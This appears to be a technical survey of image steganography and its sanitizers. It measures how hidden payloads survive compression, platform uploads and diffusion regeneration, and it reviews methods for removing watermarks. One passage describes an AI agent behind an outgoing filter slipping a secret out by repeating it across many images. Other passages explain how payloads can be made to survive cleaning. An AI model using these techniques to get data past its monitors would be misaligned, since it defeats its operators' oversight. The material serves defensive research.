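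Patterns that vary slowly across the picture survive resizing. If an image is shrunk by averaging groups of four pixels, raising all four pixels in a group by the same amount raises their average by that amount too. Tests in *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes* (2025) show that payloads in the starting noise of a diffusion model can also be surprisingly durable.

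| Processing | Complete messages recovered | Bits recovered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shrinking to 256 × 256 | 50% | 99.2% |
| Shrinking to 51 × 51 | 0% | 70.6% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 40% | 98.9% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 16.6% | 96.6% |
| Cropping to 509 × 509 | 3.4% | 98.1% |

Cropping to 509 by 509 pixels leaves few messages intact, but it corrupts fewer than 2% of the bits, which a sender could correct with a modest amount of redundancy. If the errors are independent, JPEG compression at quality 50 leaves a capacity of 0.79 bits per embedded bit, and even a picture only 51 pixels wide, far too small for most uses, leaves 0.13.

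Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, which weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones. A common blur with weights of 1, 2 and 1 in each direction halves the strength of a horizontal pattern that repeats every four pixels. A receiver who knows the weights can restore the pattern by doubling it, limited only by rounding in the blurred values. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. It removes isolated outliers, keeps edges fairly sharp and has no simple inverse.

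Morley tested both kinds of filter. The quality figures below are for full-colour PNGs. The last column covers all formats and counts only phrases that came through without an error.

| Filter | Average change (levels) | SSIM | Phrases that survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 1.6 | 0.969 | None |
| Blur, 3 × 3 pixels | 2.1 | 0.961 | Some, in simple pictures |
| Median, 3 × 3 pixels | 2.4 | 0.922 | None |
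| Median, 7 × 7 pixels | 4.6 | 0.806 | Some in the lowest bits |

The large median filter damaged the pictures most but still let some payloads through, so visible damage is a poor guide to how much of a payload is left. Morley also multiplied the JPEG coefficients by 1.1, which corrupted every phrase and lowered the PSNR to about 25 dB. A receiver who knew about this could divide by 1.1 and recover most of the payload.

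The receiver cannot undo random noise without knowing which values the sanitizer added. If the sanitizer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one level to every value and rounds the result, each lowest bit flips with a probability of 0.4954. The lowest bits of a one-megapixel colour picture can then carry only about 180 bits of message, which is less than a 256-bit encryption key. The noisy picture has a PSNR of about 48 dB.

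Noise is much less effective against a payload spread over many pixels. Suppose the sender raises 100 pixels by one level to send a 1 and lowers them by one level to send a 0, and the receiver adds up the pixel values. Leaving aside the picture's own content, which the sender knows and can allow for, the sum is +100 or −100. Noise with a standard deviation of one level per pixel changes the sum by only about 10, so the receiver practically never makes a mistake. With ten times as much noise, the receiver would still get 84% of the bits right, but the PSNR would fall to 28 dB and the image would be visibly grainy.

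### Payloads built to survive compression

A sender who expects JPEG compression can make changes larger than the rounding step, put them in coefficients that compression tends to preserve, and add error correction for those that change anyway. All three reduce how much data fits in the picture, and larger changes are also easier to see or detect.

A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has about 15,625 blocks. If the sender changes one brightness coefficient in each block by 20, the PSNR is about 40 dB and the picture carries one bit per block, or roughly 2 kilobytes in total. The lowest bits of the same picture could hold 375 kilobytes. Two kilobytes is too little for most malware but enough for about 60 encryption keys, or fewer with error correction.

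Stable coefficients are harder to find than the simple rounding example suggests, because a decoded pixel can come out below 0 or above 255. The decoder clips such a pixel to the nearest allowed value, so the next encoder gets different coefficients for that block. *Robust Steganography with Boundary-Preserving Overflow Alleviation and Adaptive Error Correction* (2024) reports that this happens most easily at the edges of blocks. Earlier remedies could change the pixels noticeably, which helps detectors. The paper proposes correcting only the blocks that overflow and adapting the error correction, so that the sender adds less redundancy.

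Such schemes can work on real platforms. *Robust image steganography against lossy JPEG compression based on embedding domain selection* (2023) reports a test on Facebook with 60 pictures, each carrying one payload bit for every ten nonzero coefficients. The receiver recovered the complete message from all 60 pictures with the paper's scheme and from 50 with an older scheme called GMAS. At this rate, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with 40,000 nonzero coefficients would carry 500 bytes.

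Larger payloads tend to survive less often. In *Using Facebook for Image Steganography* (2015), 90% of 65-byte texts hidden in small pictures with JPHS, an off-the-shelf program, survived being uploaded to Facebook. The success rate fell to 56% at 400 bytes, rose to 76% at 1,024 bytes and then gradually declined. Facebook has changed its processing since then, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

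Neural networks can also learn to hide data that survives JPEG, if their training includes a simulated compression step. *Neural Cover Selection for Image Steganography* (2024) reports error rates of at most 0.15% with one hidden bit per pixel. But the PSNR of the pictures was only 19 to 22 dB, equivalent to a typical error of 21 to 28 levels per value. Anyone comparing such a picture with the original would see the difference, though a viewer without the original might take it for a poor photograph.

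A payload designed to survive JPEG compression may still fail against a different filter. *Sterilization of image steganography using self-supervised convolutional neural network* uses a network that estimates each pixel from its neighbours without seeing the pixel itself, on the idea that the neighbours predict the picture but not the payload. The network raised the bit error rate of the decoders for GMAS and a similar scheme, DMAS, to between 0.476 and 0.511 at a PSNR above 43 dB.

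The same network did worse against payloads in the lowest bits, which JPEG destroys easily. The error rate was only about 0.35, although a comparison elsewhere in the paper gives 0.46. At 0.35, a one-megapixel colour picture could still carry about 25 kilobytes. The paper counts this as elimination because it only requires an error rate above 0.2, the same threshold as in the DM-SUDS audio test. The filter barely changed the pictures, which had a PSNR of about 49 dB afterwards, and it left many of the lowest bits intact.

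### What social platforms do to payloads

Social platforms routinely apply several of these steps to pictures, so they provide a useful natural test. For *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) shared 60,000 real and generated images on each of three platforms and compared the results with the originals. They were studying how to detect fake images and hid no payloads, but their measurements show how much the platforms would disturb a payload.

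| Platform | JPEG quality | Average PSNR | Shrinks images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 61 to 92 | 36.2 dB | wider than 720 pixels |
| X | 87 | 39.3 dB | wider than 1,200 pixels |
| Telegram | 85 | 37.1 dB | taller than 800 pixels |

X left images of up to 768 by 768 pixels unchanged, so even a payload in their lowest bits would survive.

Sun and colleagues did test payloads, hiding images with DeepMIH and uploading ten pictures by hand to each of three platforms. The hidden images survived on X and Instagram, which did not compress the pictures further, but none survived on Facebook. The result for X seems to contradict the quality of 87 that Dell'Anna and colleagues measured. Small pictures could explain the discrepancy, as could a change in X's processing between the studies or Dell'Anna and colleagues' use of the programming interface instead of manual uploads. With only ten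 pictures per platform, the test gives little evidence of how often a payload would survive.

Sun and colleagues made DeepMIH more resistant to Facebook's compression by retraining it with a simulation of that compression. The PSNR of the recovered images rose from 9.8 to 20.9 dB and their SSIM from 0.11 to 0.68. These scores are far below what DeepMIH achieves without compression, but high enough for a rough likeness of the hidden image. The researchers did not test whether the retrained network could also deliver text, where a few wrong bits matter more.

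### Fixed and random settings

A sender who knows exactly what a sanitizer does can run a copy of it, check whether the payload survives and adjust the picture until it does. A fixed JPEG quantization table makes this especially easy. *Improving Robustness of TCM-based Robust Steganography with Variable Robustness* (2022) discusses a method that starts with pictures that have already gone through a platform's compression several times. After enough passes, another pass no longer changes the coefficients, so the sender has a stable picture in which to hide the payload.

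Sun and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms vary their compression at random, though they did not test this. It should help, as the coefficient example shows. If a sender expects a step of 10 and uses the values 60 and 70 to represent 0 and 1, a step of 10 leaves both unchanged, but a step of 13 turns both into 65 and the bit is lost. When the step varies at random, the sender has to either space the values for the largest step the sanitizer might use or accept some errors and correct them with redundancy. Facebook's varying quality does not provide this protection if it depends only on the picture, because the sender can upload the same picture beforehand and check the result.

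Choosing settings at random is no stronger than always using the harshest setting in the range. A sender who designs the payload to survive JPEG compression at quality 70 will probably also get it through at 80 or 90. But random settings preserve more detail in most pictures than using quality 70 for every file, and the sender still has to prepare for the worst case. If the range contains only mild settings, randomness adds little protection.

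A sender on a social platform can also download the processed picture, check whether the payload survived and upload another copy if it did not. If one copy in ten gets through, 22 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one will. An AI agent behind an outgoing filter may never see the filtered picture. Unless the operator limits how many images it may send, though, it can send the same secret in many pictures, and the receiver can look for one that decodes.

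## Regenerating images with autoencoders and diffusion models

Blur or noise strong enough to ruin a durable payload also visibly damages the picture. Regeneration repairs the damage with a generative model, which has learned from many other pictures what grass, brick or skin usually looks like. The sanitizer first destroys the fine detail, including the payload, and the model then generates new detail that fits what remains. Because the new detail comes mostly from the model's training, the sanitizer can destroy far more than a blur would and still produce a sharp picture.

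### Squeezing the picture or burying it in noise

An autoencoder destroys detail by compressing the picture. One neural network, the encoder, turns the picture into a short list of numbers called the code, and a second, the decoder, rebuilds a picture from the code alone. Engineers train the two together to make the rebuilt picture match the original as closely as possible. The code is too short to hold every detail, so the networks learn to keep what matters most for the match, such as shapes and colours, and most of a faint payload is lost. Sanitizers often use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds randomness. For each number in the code, the encoder produces a mean and a standard deviation, and the decoder receives a random value from the distribution these define.

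A diffusion model destroys detail with noise. Starting from a picture x₀, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, the sanitizer computes

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first timestep to almost 0 at the last, which is often t = 1,000, so the choice of t determines how much noise goes in. Relative to the picture, the noise has a standard deviation of √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t). At ᾱ_t = 0.99, that is about 13 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. At ᾱ_t = 0.5, it is about 128 levels, and only large shapes remain visible. At the last timestep almost nothing of the picture is left, and so almost nothing of the payload.

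The model then estimates the noise. If its estimate is ε̂, the clean picture should be

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t.

With a perfect estimate, this formula would return the original picture, including the payload. The model removes the payload along with the noise because it cannot separate the two.

A sanitizer can use the formula once. The result is roughly an average of all the pictures that could have produced the noisy one, so it tends to be blurry. Alternatively, the sanitizer can remove the noise over many small steps, which gives a sharper picture with more invented detail. Stable Diffusion and similar systems first compress the image with an autoencoder, then add noise to the compressed code.

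### SUDS and DM-SUDS

In *SUDS*, Robinette, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a VAE only on clean images so that it would not depend on any particular hiding scheme. They describe an earlier autoencoder for removing PowerShell scripts from images. Its developers judged it by whether a detection program still flagged the cleaned files. SUDS had to remove hidden pictures, which is harder because a picture can survive small errors that would stop a script from running.

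The researchers hid pictures in carrier pictures by using the carrier's lowest bits, a network that adapts the hidden picture to its carrier (dependent deep hiding, or DDH), or a network whose output can go into any carrier (universal deep hiding, or UDH). The first carriers were 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, each of which SUDS compressed to 128 numbers.

The most convincing result comes from a classifier that the researchers deliberately corrupted by training it on 60,000 digit images, 40% of which contained a second, hidden digit and carried that digit's label. In tests, the classifier reported the hidden digit for 93.3% of the images that contained one, but for only 0.56% when SUDS cleaned the images first. The paper's PSNR figures are harder to trust. The hidden digits score 29 to 30 dB after cleaning, which would normally mean a close match, but the paper counts them as destroyed.

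SUDS removed the hidden digits at every code length tested, from 128 numbers down to 2, but it could not rebuild the carriers well with only 2 or 4 numbers. Colour photographs were also hard to preserve, because even a 32-by-32-pixel photograph has 3,072 colour values, and a code of 128 numbers loses a lot of that information.

For DM-SUDS, Robinette and colleagues replaced the VAE with a publicly available diffusion model, also not trained on hidden data. They compared several sanitizers on 1,000 pairs of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, using t = 500 for DM-SUDS. The table gives the PSNR of the cleaned picture and the correlation between the hidden picture and what the receiver recovered.

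| Sanitizer | Lowest bits | DDH | UDH | Time per picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise in frequency coefficients | 24.2 dB, 0.02 | 23.1 dB, 0.83 | 24.4 dB, 0.82 | 0.1 ms |
| SUDS | 23.0 dB, 0.00 | 22.7 dB, 0.24 | 23.3 dB, 0.04 | 0.6 ms |
| DM-SUDS | 26.2 dB, 0.01 | 24.9 dB, 0.25 | 26.7 dB, 0.04 | 101 ms |

Plain noise damaged the photographs about as much as SUDS did, but it left the pictures hidden by the two networks almost intact. SUDS and DM-SUDS both destroyed the hidden pictures. Only DM-SUDS also reached the required correlation of 0.95 with the original carrier, scoring between 0.95 and 0.97, while SUDS scored between 0.92 and 0.94. The PSNR figures include the damage done by hiding, which is considerable for DDH. Photographs in which DDH had hidden a picture had a PSNR of only 28.6 dB before any cleaning.

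The researchers then tried larger images, 128 by 128 pixels, from ImageNet. They tested DDH again, and also PRIS, a hiding network built to survive JPEG compression, on 500 containers (their word for carriers with a payload).

| Hiding network | Correlation with original carrier | Correlation of hidden picture | PSNR | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDH | 0.98 | 0.04 | 28.4 dB | 2.2 s |
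| PRIS | 0.96 | 0.30 | 28.9 dB | 1.6 s |

The pictures hidden with PRIS only just count as destroyed, because their average of 0.30 is right at the limit. A good share of the individual pictures probably exceeded it. PRIS's training also did not include a diffusion model, and a sender who knew about DM-SUDS could retrain the network to resist it.

Run time is a practical obstacle. The larger pictures have 16 times as many pixels as the smaller ones and took 16 to 22 times as long to process. At that rate, a one-megapixel picture would take around two minutes.

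The researchers also varied the timestep from 25 to 1,000. At t = 25, a boat in one hidden picture was still recognisable after cleaning, while at t = 1,000 the carrier was blurry. Fewer than half of the timesteps met both criteria. Pictures hidden with DDH needed the most noise.

To find out what the noise contributed, the researchers left it out and gave the image containing the hidden picture directly to the denoising network. This removed the hidden picture best at t = 500. At higher timesteps the picture became more legible again, and at t = 1,000 a viewer could still make it out. With added noise, higher timesteps always removed more. The researchers conclude that the added noise is responsible for most of the removal.

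A reproduction of DM-SUDS should measure the noise rather than rely on the timestep number, 500. On the usual cosine schedule, the midpoint means noise of about 129 levels, and it is surprising that a model could restore an image from that to within 13 levels of the original (26 dB). The paper's denoising formula also removes only one timestep's worth of noise, far too little to restore an image at t = 500, so the software probably uses a different procedure.

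### What the removal theorem guarantees

*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector can find a watermark after an image is regenerated. The sanitizer adds noise to an embedding of the image, written φ, which can be either the pixels or an encoder's output.

- Δ is an upper limit on the total size of the mark, ‖x_w − x‖, where x is the clean picture and x_w the marked one. To find the total size, square the change in every pixel value, add up the squares and take the root.
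- L is the embedding's local Lipschitz constant. It limits how large the mark is after embedding: ‖φ(x_w) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖x_w − x‖.
- σ is the standard deviation of the independent Gaussian noise that the sanitizer adds to each number in the embedding.

Whatever model then rebuilds the picture, any detector with a false-positive rate of ε₁ misses marked pictures at a rate ε₂ of at least

ε₂ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁) − LΔ/σ),

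where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

In the proof, adding noise turns the clean and marked pictures into two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, with centres at most LΔ apart. Only the position along the line between the centres helps to tell them apart, so the detector faces the textbook problem of deciding whether one number came from a normal distribution around 0 or around LΔ/σ. The best possible test for that problem has exactly the error rates in the formula. Rebuilding the picture cannot help the detector, because processing noisy data never adds information about what was there before the noise.

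Everything depends on the ratio LΔ/σ. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the guarantee is as follows.

| LΔ/σ | Share of marks that any detector must miss |
| --- | --- |
| 0.86 | at least 93% |
| 1 | at least 91% |
| 2 | at least 63% |
| 3 | at least 25% |
| 5 | at least 0.4% |

In a grey picture of 512 by 512 pixels, a mark at a PSNR of 40 dB is hard to see. It changes a typical pixel by 2.55 levels, so its Euclidean size Δ over the whole picture is 512 × 2.55, or about 1,306 levels. If the sanitizer adds noise to the pixels at 30 dB, σ is about 8 levels and Δ/σ is about 160. With L = 1, the right value for raw pixels, the theorem then guarantees practically nothing.

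Zhao and colleagues illustrate their theorem with σ = 1.16Δ, which corresponds to the 0.86 in the table. For the grey picture, this would mean noise of about 1,500 levels, six times the range from black to white. With noise of 8 levels, the same guarantee covers only very small marks, up to about 48 pixels changed by one level each.

The ratio is so high because a detector can add up weak evidence from the whole picture, just as the receiver in the previous section could read a payload spread over 100 noisy pixels. The theorem also has to hold for a detector that has both the mark and the original picture.

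An embedding that shrinks the mark improves the guarantee. If the payload sits only in the lowest bits and the embedding removes those bits, both versions of the picture become identical, so L is 0 and no noise is necessary. A filter that removes fine patterns does the same to a mark consisting only of them. But an embedding that doesn't suit the mark can push L above 1. For example, rounding to 64 levels can turn a difference of one level into four, as with 180 and 181 above.

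If a mark looks like random noise, an embedding that reduces an image of n pixels to d numbers shrinks the mark to about √(d/n) of its size. Keeping one number for every 16 pixels lowers the ratio in the example from 160 to 40, which is still too high for the theorem to guarantee anything. Lowering the ratio to 0.86 this way would require an embedding that describes the whole picture with seven numbers.

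The sender can also design a mark that the embedding preserves. Zhao and colleagues suggest a very small upper bound on L, √k/n, for a filter that keeps only the k lowest frequencies. This bound cannot hold for every mark, because one made entirely of those frequencies would pass through at full size, with L = 1. They do concede that neural encoders may preserve some marks. The encoders considerably shrank the marks they measured, but tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture can greatly change an encoder's output. A mark designed that way would grow in the embedding and resist regeneration.

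Repeating a mark weakens the guarantee further. If a sender puts the same mark into k pictures, their combined ratio is √k times that of a single picture. At a single-picture ratio of 0.86, any detector must miss at least 93% of marks that appear in only one picture. If 20 pictures share a mark, that minimum falls to about 6%.

A second theorem in the paper concerns image quality. If a denoiser restores the clean picture to within some distance with failure probability δ, it restores the marked picture to within the same distance of the clean one with failure probability at most e^(L²Δ²/σ²) · √δ. When LΔ equals σ and δ is one in 10,000, this bound is 2.7%. When LΔ is 160 times σ, the bound is far above 1, so it gives no guarantee.

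Strictly speaking, the removal theorem does not cover VAEs, because the noise in a VAE depends on the image. In an extreme case, the encoder could add noise only to unmarked images, which would reveal which images are marked.

In practice, regeneration works much better than the theorem guarantees. Zhao and colleagues tested four published watermarks on 500 photographs and 500 generated pictures. Regeneration with VAEs and with a diffusion model removed more than 99% of the marks for three of them. Only diffusion with a lot of noise removed the fourth, StegaStamp. StegaStamp's changes to the photographs were also roughly four times as big, with a PSNR of 28.5 dB compared with 39 to 42 dB for the others. This fits the theory, in which a larger Δ takes more noise to hide. The theory doesn't explain why the other three marks were so easy to remove. The likely reasons are that real detectors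 are far worse than the ideal one and that the rebuilding model discards part of the mark along with the noise. A sanitizer's designer can't rely on either if the sender is free to build a better decoder.

### From single marks to whole messages

The removal theorem covers whether a mark is present. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to hidden messages and to ordinary editing. Many editing tools now add noise to a picture and rebuild it, for example to insert an object or follow a written instruction, so they can erase a payload by accident.

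Their starting point is how easily a receiver can tell two messages apart after the noise. For two loaded versions of a picture, x and x′, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, is

ᾱ/(2(1 − ᾱ)) · ‖x − x′‖².

Averaging this over pairs of messages gives an upper limit on the mutual information I between the message and the noisy picture. No later processing can raise I. By Fano's inequality, a receiver gets a random B-bit message wrong with probability at least 1 − (I + 1)/B, where I is in bits. If only 64 bits of information about a 256-bit key get through, the receiver fails to recover the whole key at least 74.6% of the time.

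Gu and colleagues correctly conclude that the information about the payload falls towards zero as the edit gets stronger, but the information about the picture falls too. For the grey picture above, with payloads at 40 dB and noise at 30 dB, their upper limit is about 38,000 bits. The real figure may be much lower, but the theory does not rule out a payload of several kilobytes.

The paper describes all its numerical results as hypothetical, as does *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026), which makes a similar case about diffusion editing, so neither is good evidence of how often payloads survive. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) reports decoding accuracy below 25% for three watermarks after diffusion regeneration and, in a second test, not a single correct payload bit in any picture for two of them. Guessing would get about half the bits right, so either the decoder gave no output or the paper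 counts something other than bits. Its figures are therefore difficult to interpret and aren't good evidence of payload survival either.

### Adding an adversarial step

Heavy noise degrades image quality and many denoising steps take time, so Frants and Agaian looked for a method that needs very little noise and very few steps. Their four-stage method, Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization (ADS), targets Pulsar and similar schemes, whose receivers retrace the steps of a diffusion model to read the payload.

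1. Add a minimal amount of noise, the amount for t = 1.
2. Let the model estimate the clean picture, and measure how far the estimate is from the real one.
3. Calculate for every value in the noisy picture whether raising or lowering it would make the estimate worse, and shift it slightly in that direction.
4. Remove the noise in a single jump.

The third stage is based on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes calculated to make a neural network fail. A picture that the model reconstructs badly should also disrupt a receiver that depends on the model. One variant of ADS shifts each colour channel independently, while the other shifts a pixel's three channels together to avoid specks of false colour.

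Frants and Agaian tested ADS on 64 Pulsar images of 256 by 256 pixels, each with an 8,192-byte payload. The table adds an estimate of how many message bits each image could still carry, calculated from the capacity formula, assuming symmetric, independent errors.

| Processing | Decoding failed | Bit error rate | Bits left | PSNR | LPIPS | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.6% | 0.288 | 8,800 | – | 0 | 0.3 ms |
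| One noise-and-denoise step | 7.8% | 0.470 | 170 | 50.5 dB | 0.0008 | 28 ms |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89.1% | 0.485 | 41 | 43.4 dB | 0.0028 | 1.8 ms |
| ADS, channels together | 98.4% | 0.486 | 39 | 46.3 dB | 0.0022 | 83 ms |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 100% | 0.493 | 10 | 37.5 dB | 0.0126 | 1.7 ms |
| ADS, channels separate | 100% | 0.495 | 6 | 43.8 dB | 0.0048 | 83 ms |

Judged by the error rate, a single noise-and-denoise step did most of the damage, reducing the estimated capacity from about 8,800 bits to 170, and the adversarial step removed most of the rest. The failure rates instead suggest that the first step barely hurts decoding and the adversarial step stops it, but they use the 0.48 threshold discussed earlier, which counts even nearly random output as a success. All the capacity estimates are somewhat low because they use the average error rate, and images with fewer errors than average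 can carry disproportionately more.

The threshold also exaggerates the advantage of ADS over JPEG. Decoding failed in 89.1% of attempts after JPEG compression at quality 90 and in 98.4% after ADS with the channels together, but the error rates were almost the same, at 0.485 and 0.486. ADS mainly improves on JPEG by changing the picture less. JPEG stopped all decoding only at quality 70, where its LPIPS was more than twice that of ADS with separate channels.

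However, JPEG compression is about 50 times faster than ADS. At 83 ms per picture, ADS would need 23 hours on one graphics card to clean a million small pictures, while JPEG compression at quality 70 would take less than half an hour.

Shifting the channels together seems to make little difference in itself. At half the usual strength, the variant with separate channels also stopped 98.4% of decoding, with a PSNR of 46.5 dB and an LPIPS of 0.0021, practically the same scores as the coupled variant at full strength. The coupled shift is smaller at the same setting. Frants and Agaian saw fewer colour specks in smooth areas with the coupled variant, but they compared the two at equal settings, so the smaller shift could explain the difference.

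ADS also had an advantage that a real sanitizer would lack, because it calculated its shifts with the same diffusion model that Pulsar had used to make the pictures. It might be much less effective against a sender who uses a different model, and Frants and Agaian suggest combining several models in future work. They also passed the cleaned pictures to the decoder without saving them as ordinary 8-bit files. A real gateway would have to save them, and the rounding might have damaged the payload a little more.

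### What the model loses and invents

The removal theorem applies to any difference between two versions of an image, whether that difference is a payload or a small detail of the picture. Noise that hides one difference from an ideal detector also hides any other that is no larger. For example, a 3 and an 8 in small print might differ in six pixels, by 100 levels each. The L2 norm of that difference is about 245 levels, less than a fifth of that of the 40 dB mark in the earlier example. Pixel noise strong enough to guarantee the removal of that mark would also make the digit unreadable.

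Regeneration is useful only if the model treats strokes of ink differently from payload patterns. A good model tends to preserve the strokes because they are common in training pictures, while payload patterns are not. But when the noise leaves too little of the original detail, its output is only a guess. With noise of 128 levels, even a perfect reader who knew that the digit was either a 3 or an 8 would choose wrongly about 17% of the time. Large print is much safer. The altered digit on the scanned invoice in the section on measurement differed in 60 pixels by the full 255 levels, and noise of this strength would almost never hide such a difference.

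A sanitizer that removes the noise in a single step tends to produce a blurred mixture of the 3 and the 8, so anyone can see that the digit is unreliable. Removing the noise in many small steps tends to produce a crisp digit, which may be the wrong one.

Compressing the image can lose text even before noise is added. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which Zhao and colleagues used, stores each block of 8 by 8 colour pixels as four numbers, and a small letter may be no bigger than one block. The VAEs in their tests visibly blurred the pictures but scored better than diffusion on PSNR and SSIM.

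There is little direct evidence on how cleaning affects text. The closest is the classifier test by Robinette and colleagues, which included 5,000 digits without a payload. The classifier recognised 98.0% of them before cleaning and 97.2% afterwards, a drop of about 40 digits. Some of those digits may have changed shape, and others may only have been too blurred for a classifier trained on sharp ones. If each digit on a 20-digit invoice had the same added risk of being misread, about one invoice in six would contain a new error.

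These studies report no measurements of how well faces are preserved. CIFAR-10 consists of animals and vehicles, and the tests of DM-SUDS and ADS scored pictures by pixels or general visual similarity, not by whether a person was still recognisable. The method itself creates a risk, because two people can differ in small details around the eyes and mouth, and a model that has lost those details will fill in plausible ones from other faces, so the result may look flawless but resemble someone else.

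Errors in other fine detail are easy to overlook. *Vanishing Watermarks* describes a regenerated street scene almost identical to the original except for the colour and reflections of some parked cars. Editing tools can change more because, as Gu and colleagues note, inserting an object requires the model to create shadows, reflections and textures around it. The colour of a car might matter in a picture for an insurance claim. An operator who regenerates every file should keep the originals in quarantine so that someone can check a disputed detail.

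## Watermarks that survive regeneration, and the methods tested on them

Regeneration can replace a picture's fine detail, but it has to keep the layout so that the picture still shows the same thing. Many watermarking programs add a faint pattern to a finished picture, and regeneration replaces most of that pattern along with the detail. In *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of image watermarks, regeneration pushed the error rates of the vast majority of such marks towards 0.5 and their detection rates towards zero. A mark that helps determine the layout is much harder to remove.

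### Marks in the starting noise

The random noise from which a diffusion model starts largely determines the composition of the picture, so the same prompt with different noise gives a different scene. A provider can therefore mark a picture before generating it by choosing the noise. To check for the mark, a detector usually runs the model backwards to estimate the noise from the finished picture, as the receiver does with the diffusion payloads described in the first section.

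Such a mark is very large by the removal theorem's measure, because the picture would have looked different without it. Viewers don't notice the mark, since they have no unmarked version to compare with the picture.

Tree-Ring, from 2023, is an early example. As Kong, Yuan and colleagues explain in *MarkCleaner* (2026), the provider converts the starting noise into frequency coefficients and overwrites some of the low frequencies with a fixed pattern of rings. The detector estimates the noise, converts it in the same way and computes

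d = (1/|M|) Σ |k_u − Ẑ_u|.

Here M is the set of overwritten frequencies, k_u is the pattern's value at frequency u, and Ẑ_u is the estimated value. If the average difference d is below a threshold, the picture counts as marked. Tree-Ring carries no message, so the detector can only detect whether the mark is present.

Gaussian Shading carries a message in the starting noise, where the message's bits determine which part of the normal distribution each value comes from. In the simplest version, a 1 gives a positive value and a 0 a negative one. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the generator in most of the tests below, starts from 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 noise values, so this version could repeat a 64-bit message 256 times.

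*MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. After regeneration with a diffusion model, the decoder for Gaussian Shading still got 99.7% of the bits right. Bit accuracy for Stable Signature, which a modified image decoder adds at the end of generation, fell to 48.8%, no better than guessing.

### SERUM

Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, mix a fixed noise pattern A into fresh starting noise η:

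η′ = √(1 − α) · η + √α · A.

The weights keep the noise at its normal strength. With α = 0.5, the value used in the main tests, half the variance in every marked picture's starting noise comes from the same pattern. A small neural network is trained to recognise the pattern's effect on the finished picture, so detection doesn't require running the model backwards. The network checks 5,000 pictures in 2.5 minutes, while the rival detectors that estimate the noise need about two hours.

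The table gives the share of marked pictures that each detector found at a 1% false positive rate. RingID and GaussMarker also put their marks in the starting noise, while TrustMark adds its mark to the finished picture.

| Processing | SERUM | RingID | GaussMarker | TrustMark | Stable Signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 57.6% | 2.7% |
| Light diffusion | 99.7% | 98.2% | 89.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
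| Controlled regeneration | 99.6% | 77.8% | 91.1% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Stronger diffusion | 88.5% | 32.6% | 9.7% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Image-to-video model | 58.2% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 23.2% | 1.6% |

Random guessing would detect 1% of the marks, so diffusion of either strength wiped out TrustMark and Stable Signature. Controlled regeneration starts from fresh random noise and uses the original only as a guide to content and layout. SERUM's mark could only have reached the new picture through that guidance, so at least part of the mark must be in what the picture visibly shows.

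The designers ran these tests themselves, and independent tests could give lower figures. For ordinary edits such as cropping, Kociszewski and colleagues also set a separate detection threshold for each kind of edit. An operator could not do that without knowing how a picture had been edited.

Much of SERUM's advantage comes from how its detector is trained. When trained only on unedited pictures, the detector found 52.3% of the marks after stronger diffusion. Adding rotated, cropped, compressed and otherwise edited pictures raised this to 88.5%, even though neither version was trained on regenerated pictures. The effect was even larger for rotated pictures, where the detector found 18.5% of the marks after training on every edit except rotation and 99.3% once rotation was included.

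SERUM can also identify users. The researchers trained detectors for 135 patterns and gave each user a different pair, which allows 9,045 users, or about 13 bits per picture. The system identified the right user for 99.8% of unedited pictures and 82.6% of rotated ones. This design doesn't scale to long messages, because encoding 64 bits with pairs of patterns would require about six billion trained detectors.

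### Recent removal methods

Other researchers have looked for ways to remove such marks without access to the detector or the key. Next-frame prediction, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, treats a picture as the first frame of a video and generates a plausible next frame. In tests by Kong and colleagues, it reduced the average detection rate of twelve marks from 98% to 6%. But the new frame is a different picture, in which objects may have moved. The method scored 1.58 on a composite quality score that Cao and colleagues use, where higher is better, while the other removal methods scored between 3.0 and 3.9.

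Kong and colleagues' MarkCleaner redraws a picture with its contents very slightly displaced, so that the detector looks for the pattern in the wrong place. On average across the same twelve schemes, 1.4% of marks remained detectable, close to the 1% expected from guessing. When the researchers trained the network without the displacement, the marks in that test stayed fully detectable.

Kong and colleagues describe the results as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but their LPIPS of 0.63 would normally mean a drastic change. The LPIPS figures are probably wrong, because in four of the table's five rows the LPIPS and the score for how well a picture matches its prompt add up to exactly 1.

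MarkNull adjusts a picture's compressed code until the code no longer correlates with the starting noise that a public model estimates for the picture. Cao and colleagues tested it on nine watermarks, using 100 pictures for each. Average bit accuracy fell to 53.1% for the eight watermarks that carry a message. The detector still found the ninth, Tree-Ring, in 43% of pictures. MarkNull had the best composite quality score, 3.93.

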